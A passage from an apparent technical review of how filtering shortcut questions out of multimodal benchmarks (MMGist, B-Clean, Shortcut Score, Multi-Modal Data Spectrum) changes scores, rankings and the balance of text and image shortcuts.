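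The filtering changed the mix of skills considerably. MMGist kept 96.0% of the questions from ZeroBench, a very difficult visual benchmark, but only 15.7% of those from MMMU. The average score of 27 models fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert-knowledge questions, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic. Overall scores before and after filtering therefore cover different mixes of tasks. Most of the remaining knowledge questions are also ones that the models used for filtering could not answer from memory, which may favour larger models that know more.

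The filtering lowered scores by 20.3 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the 27 models. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and the top three models stayed the same. Of the five models that had served as the text filter, two rose, two fell and one kept its place, although they might have been expected to lose most. The removed questions therefore mattered much more for claims about how much models can do than for claims about which of them is better.

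Yuan and colleagues also report that filtering made the benchmark 78% better at separating models, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean). Most of that increase comes from the lower mean. The gap between the top five and bottom five models is a better measure of how much easier it became to tell models apart, and it grew by about 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

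Korkut and colleagues' filter avoids discarding questions merely because models can answer them without the video. Their Shortcut Score is

S = T − V

where T is high if text-only models answer correctly and confidently, and V is the average amount by which the video raises the probability that vision-language models give to the correct answer, scaled so that a rise from chance to certainty counts as 1. They keep questions with a score of at most 0.1. For example, a question with T = 0.6 and V = 0.2 scores 0.4 and is out. With the same T but V = 0.8, it scores −0.2 and stays, since the video clearly helps.

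They compared this with B-Clean and with LLM-Inspector, which removes questions that a panel of text-only models gets right. The table shows results on MM-AU for LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the filtering. The blind scores are the published Blind Gaps plus the 20% expected from guessing.

| Filter | Questions left | No video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,453 | 45.7% | 45.5% |
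| LLM-Inspector | 1,252 | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| B-Clean | 701 | 15.0% | 23.5% |
| Shortcut Score | 836 | 30.4% | 37.8% |

Korkut and colleagues report a Visual Gain of −19.91 for B-Clean and conclude that the method removes visually useful questions. But by their definition, the two accuracies in the B-Clean row give a gain of +8.6 points, the largest in the table. The same problem occurs on VRU-Accident, where they report −10.65 but their other figures imply +30.6. In each case, at least one number must be wrong, so this comparison doesn't show that the Shortcut Score is better than B-Clean.

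B-Clean pushed the blind score below chance, even for a model it had not used as a filter. Models tend to prefer the same options, so removing the questions where the preferred option was right leaves a set where that option is wrong more often than chance would predict. A developer who knew this could raise a model's score by having it avoid the preferred option, much as researchers could exploit the reversed answers in VQA-CP.

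The Shortcut Score has a different weakness, because it favours questions on which the video already helps the filtering models. A question that needs careful viewing but that none of these models can answer has a V near zero, or a negative V if the video misleads them, so it is less protected from removal. The filtered benchmark may therefore contain too few questions that would show whether future models use video better.

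### Whether removing text shortcuts creates image shortcuts

A model can also answer from the image and the options while ignoring the question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, measured both kinds of shortcut on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. To test the text alone, they replaced each image with one from another question. They consider this better than using a blank image, which a model rarely encounters and may respond to unpredictably. To test the image alone, they kept the answer options but replaced the question with another one. The scores below come from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models from 2024.

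| Benchmark | Correct image and question | Image swapped | Question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| MMStar | 50% | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| MMBench, English | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

MMBench had the strongest image-only shortcut. With the correct image but the wrong question, the models still scored 72%, 41 points more than when both were swapped. On MMStar, which focuses on vision, a model gained nothing from the text alone but ten points from the image alone. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image shortcuts. They count only four of the 23 benchmarks, including POPE, as requiring both the image and the question.

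Most of this evidence compares different benchmarks, not the same one before and after shortcuts were removed, so MMBench may have had its image shortcut from the start. MMMU and MMMU-Pro allow a rough check, because MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer. The advantage from text alone fell from 11 points to 2, while the advantage from the image alone stayed at 4. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the image-only advantage fell from 13 points to 8. In this case, removing text shortcuts does not seem to have created image shortcuts. However, MMMU-Pro also differs from MMMU in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing those questions.

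Filtering can still increase the share of a benchmark's questions that have image shortcuts. Suppose 40 of 100 questions can be answered from the text alone, 20 from the image and options alone, and 40 only from the question, image and options together. Removing the first 40 with a text filter raises the share with an image shortcut from 20% to 33%.

The two kinds of shortcut also undermine different claims about what a model can do. If the options are a giraffe, a bus, a kettle and a chair, a model can often pick the right one by recognising what is in the picture. A high score is then still evidence of object recognition, but not of the ability to work out what a question requires. On a benchmark with a text shortcut, a high score may not be evidence of any visual ability.

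Madaan and colleagues recommend questions whose answer changes when either the image or the question changes. POPE does this by pairing each image with some questions whose answer is "yes" and others whose answer is "no". Balanced pairs change only the image and keep the question the same. A multiple-choice benchmark could vary the question by reusing the same options for several questions about one picture, each with a different correct answer. Results on POPE show a limit of this approach. Neither the text alone nor the image alone helped the Cambrian models much, but the models that Lan and colleagues tested could often answer the questions from the rest of the scene.
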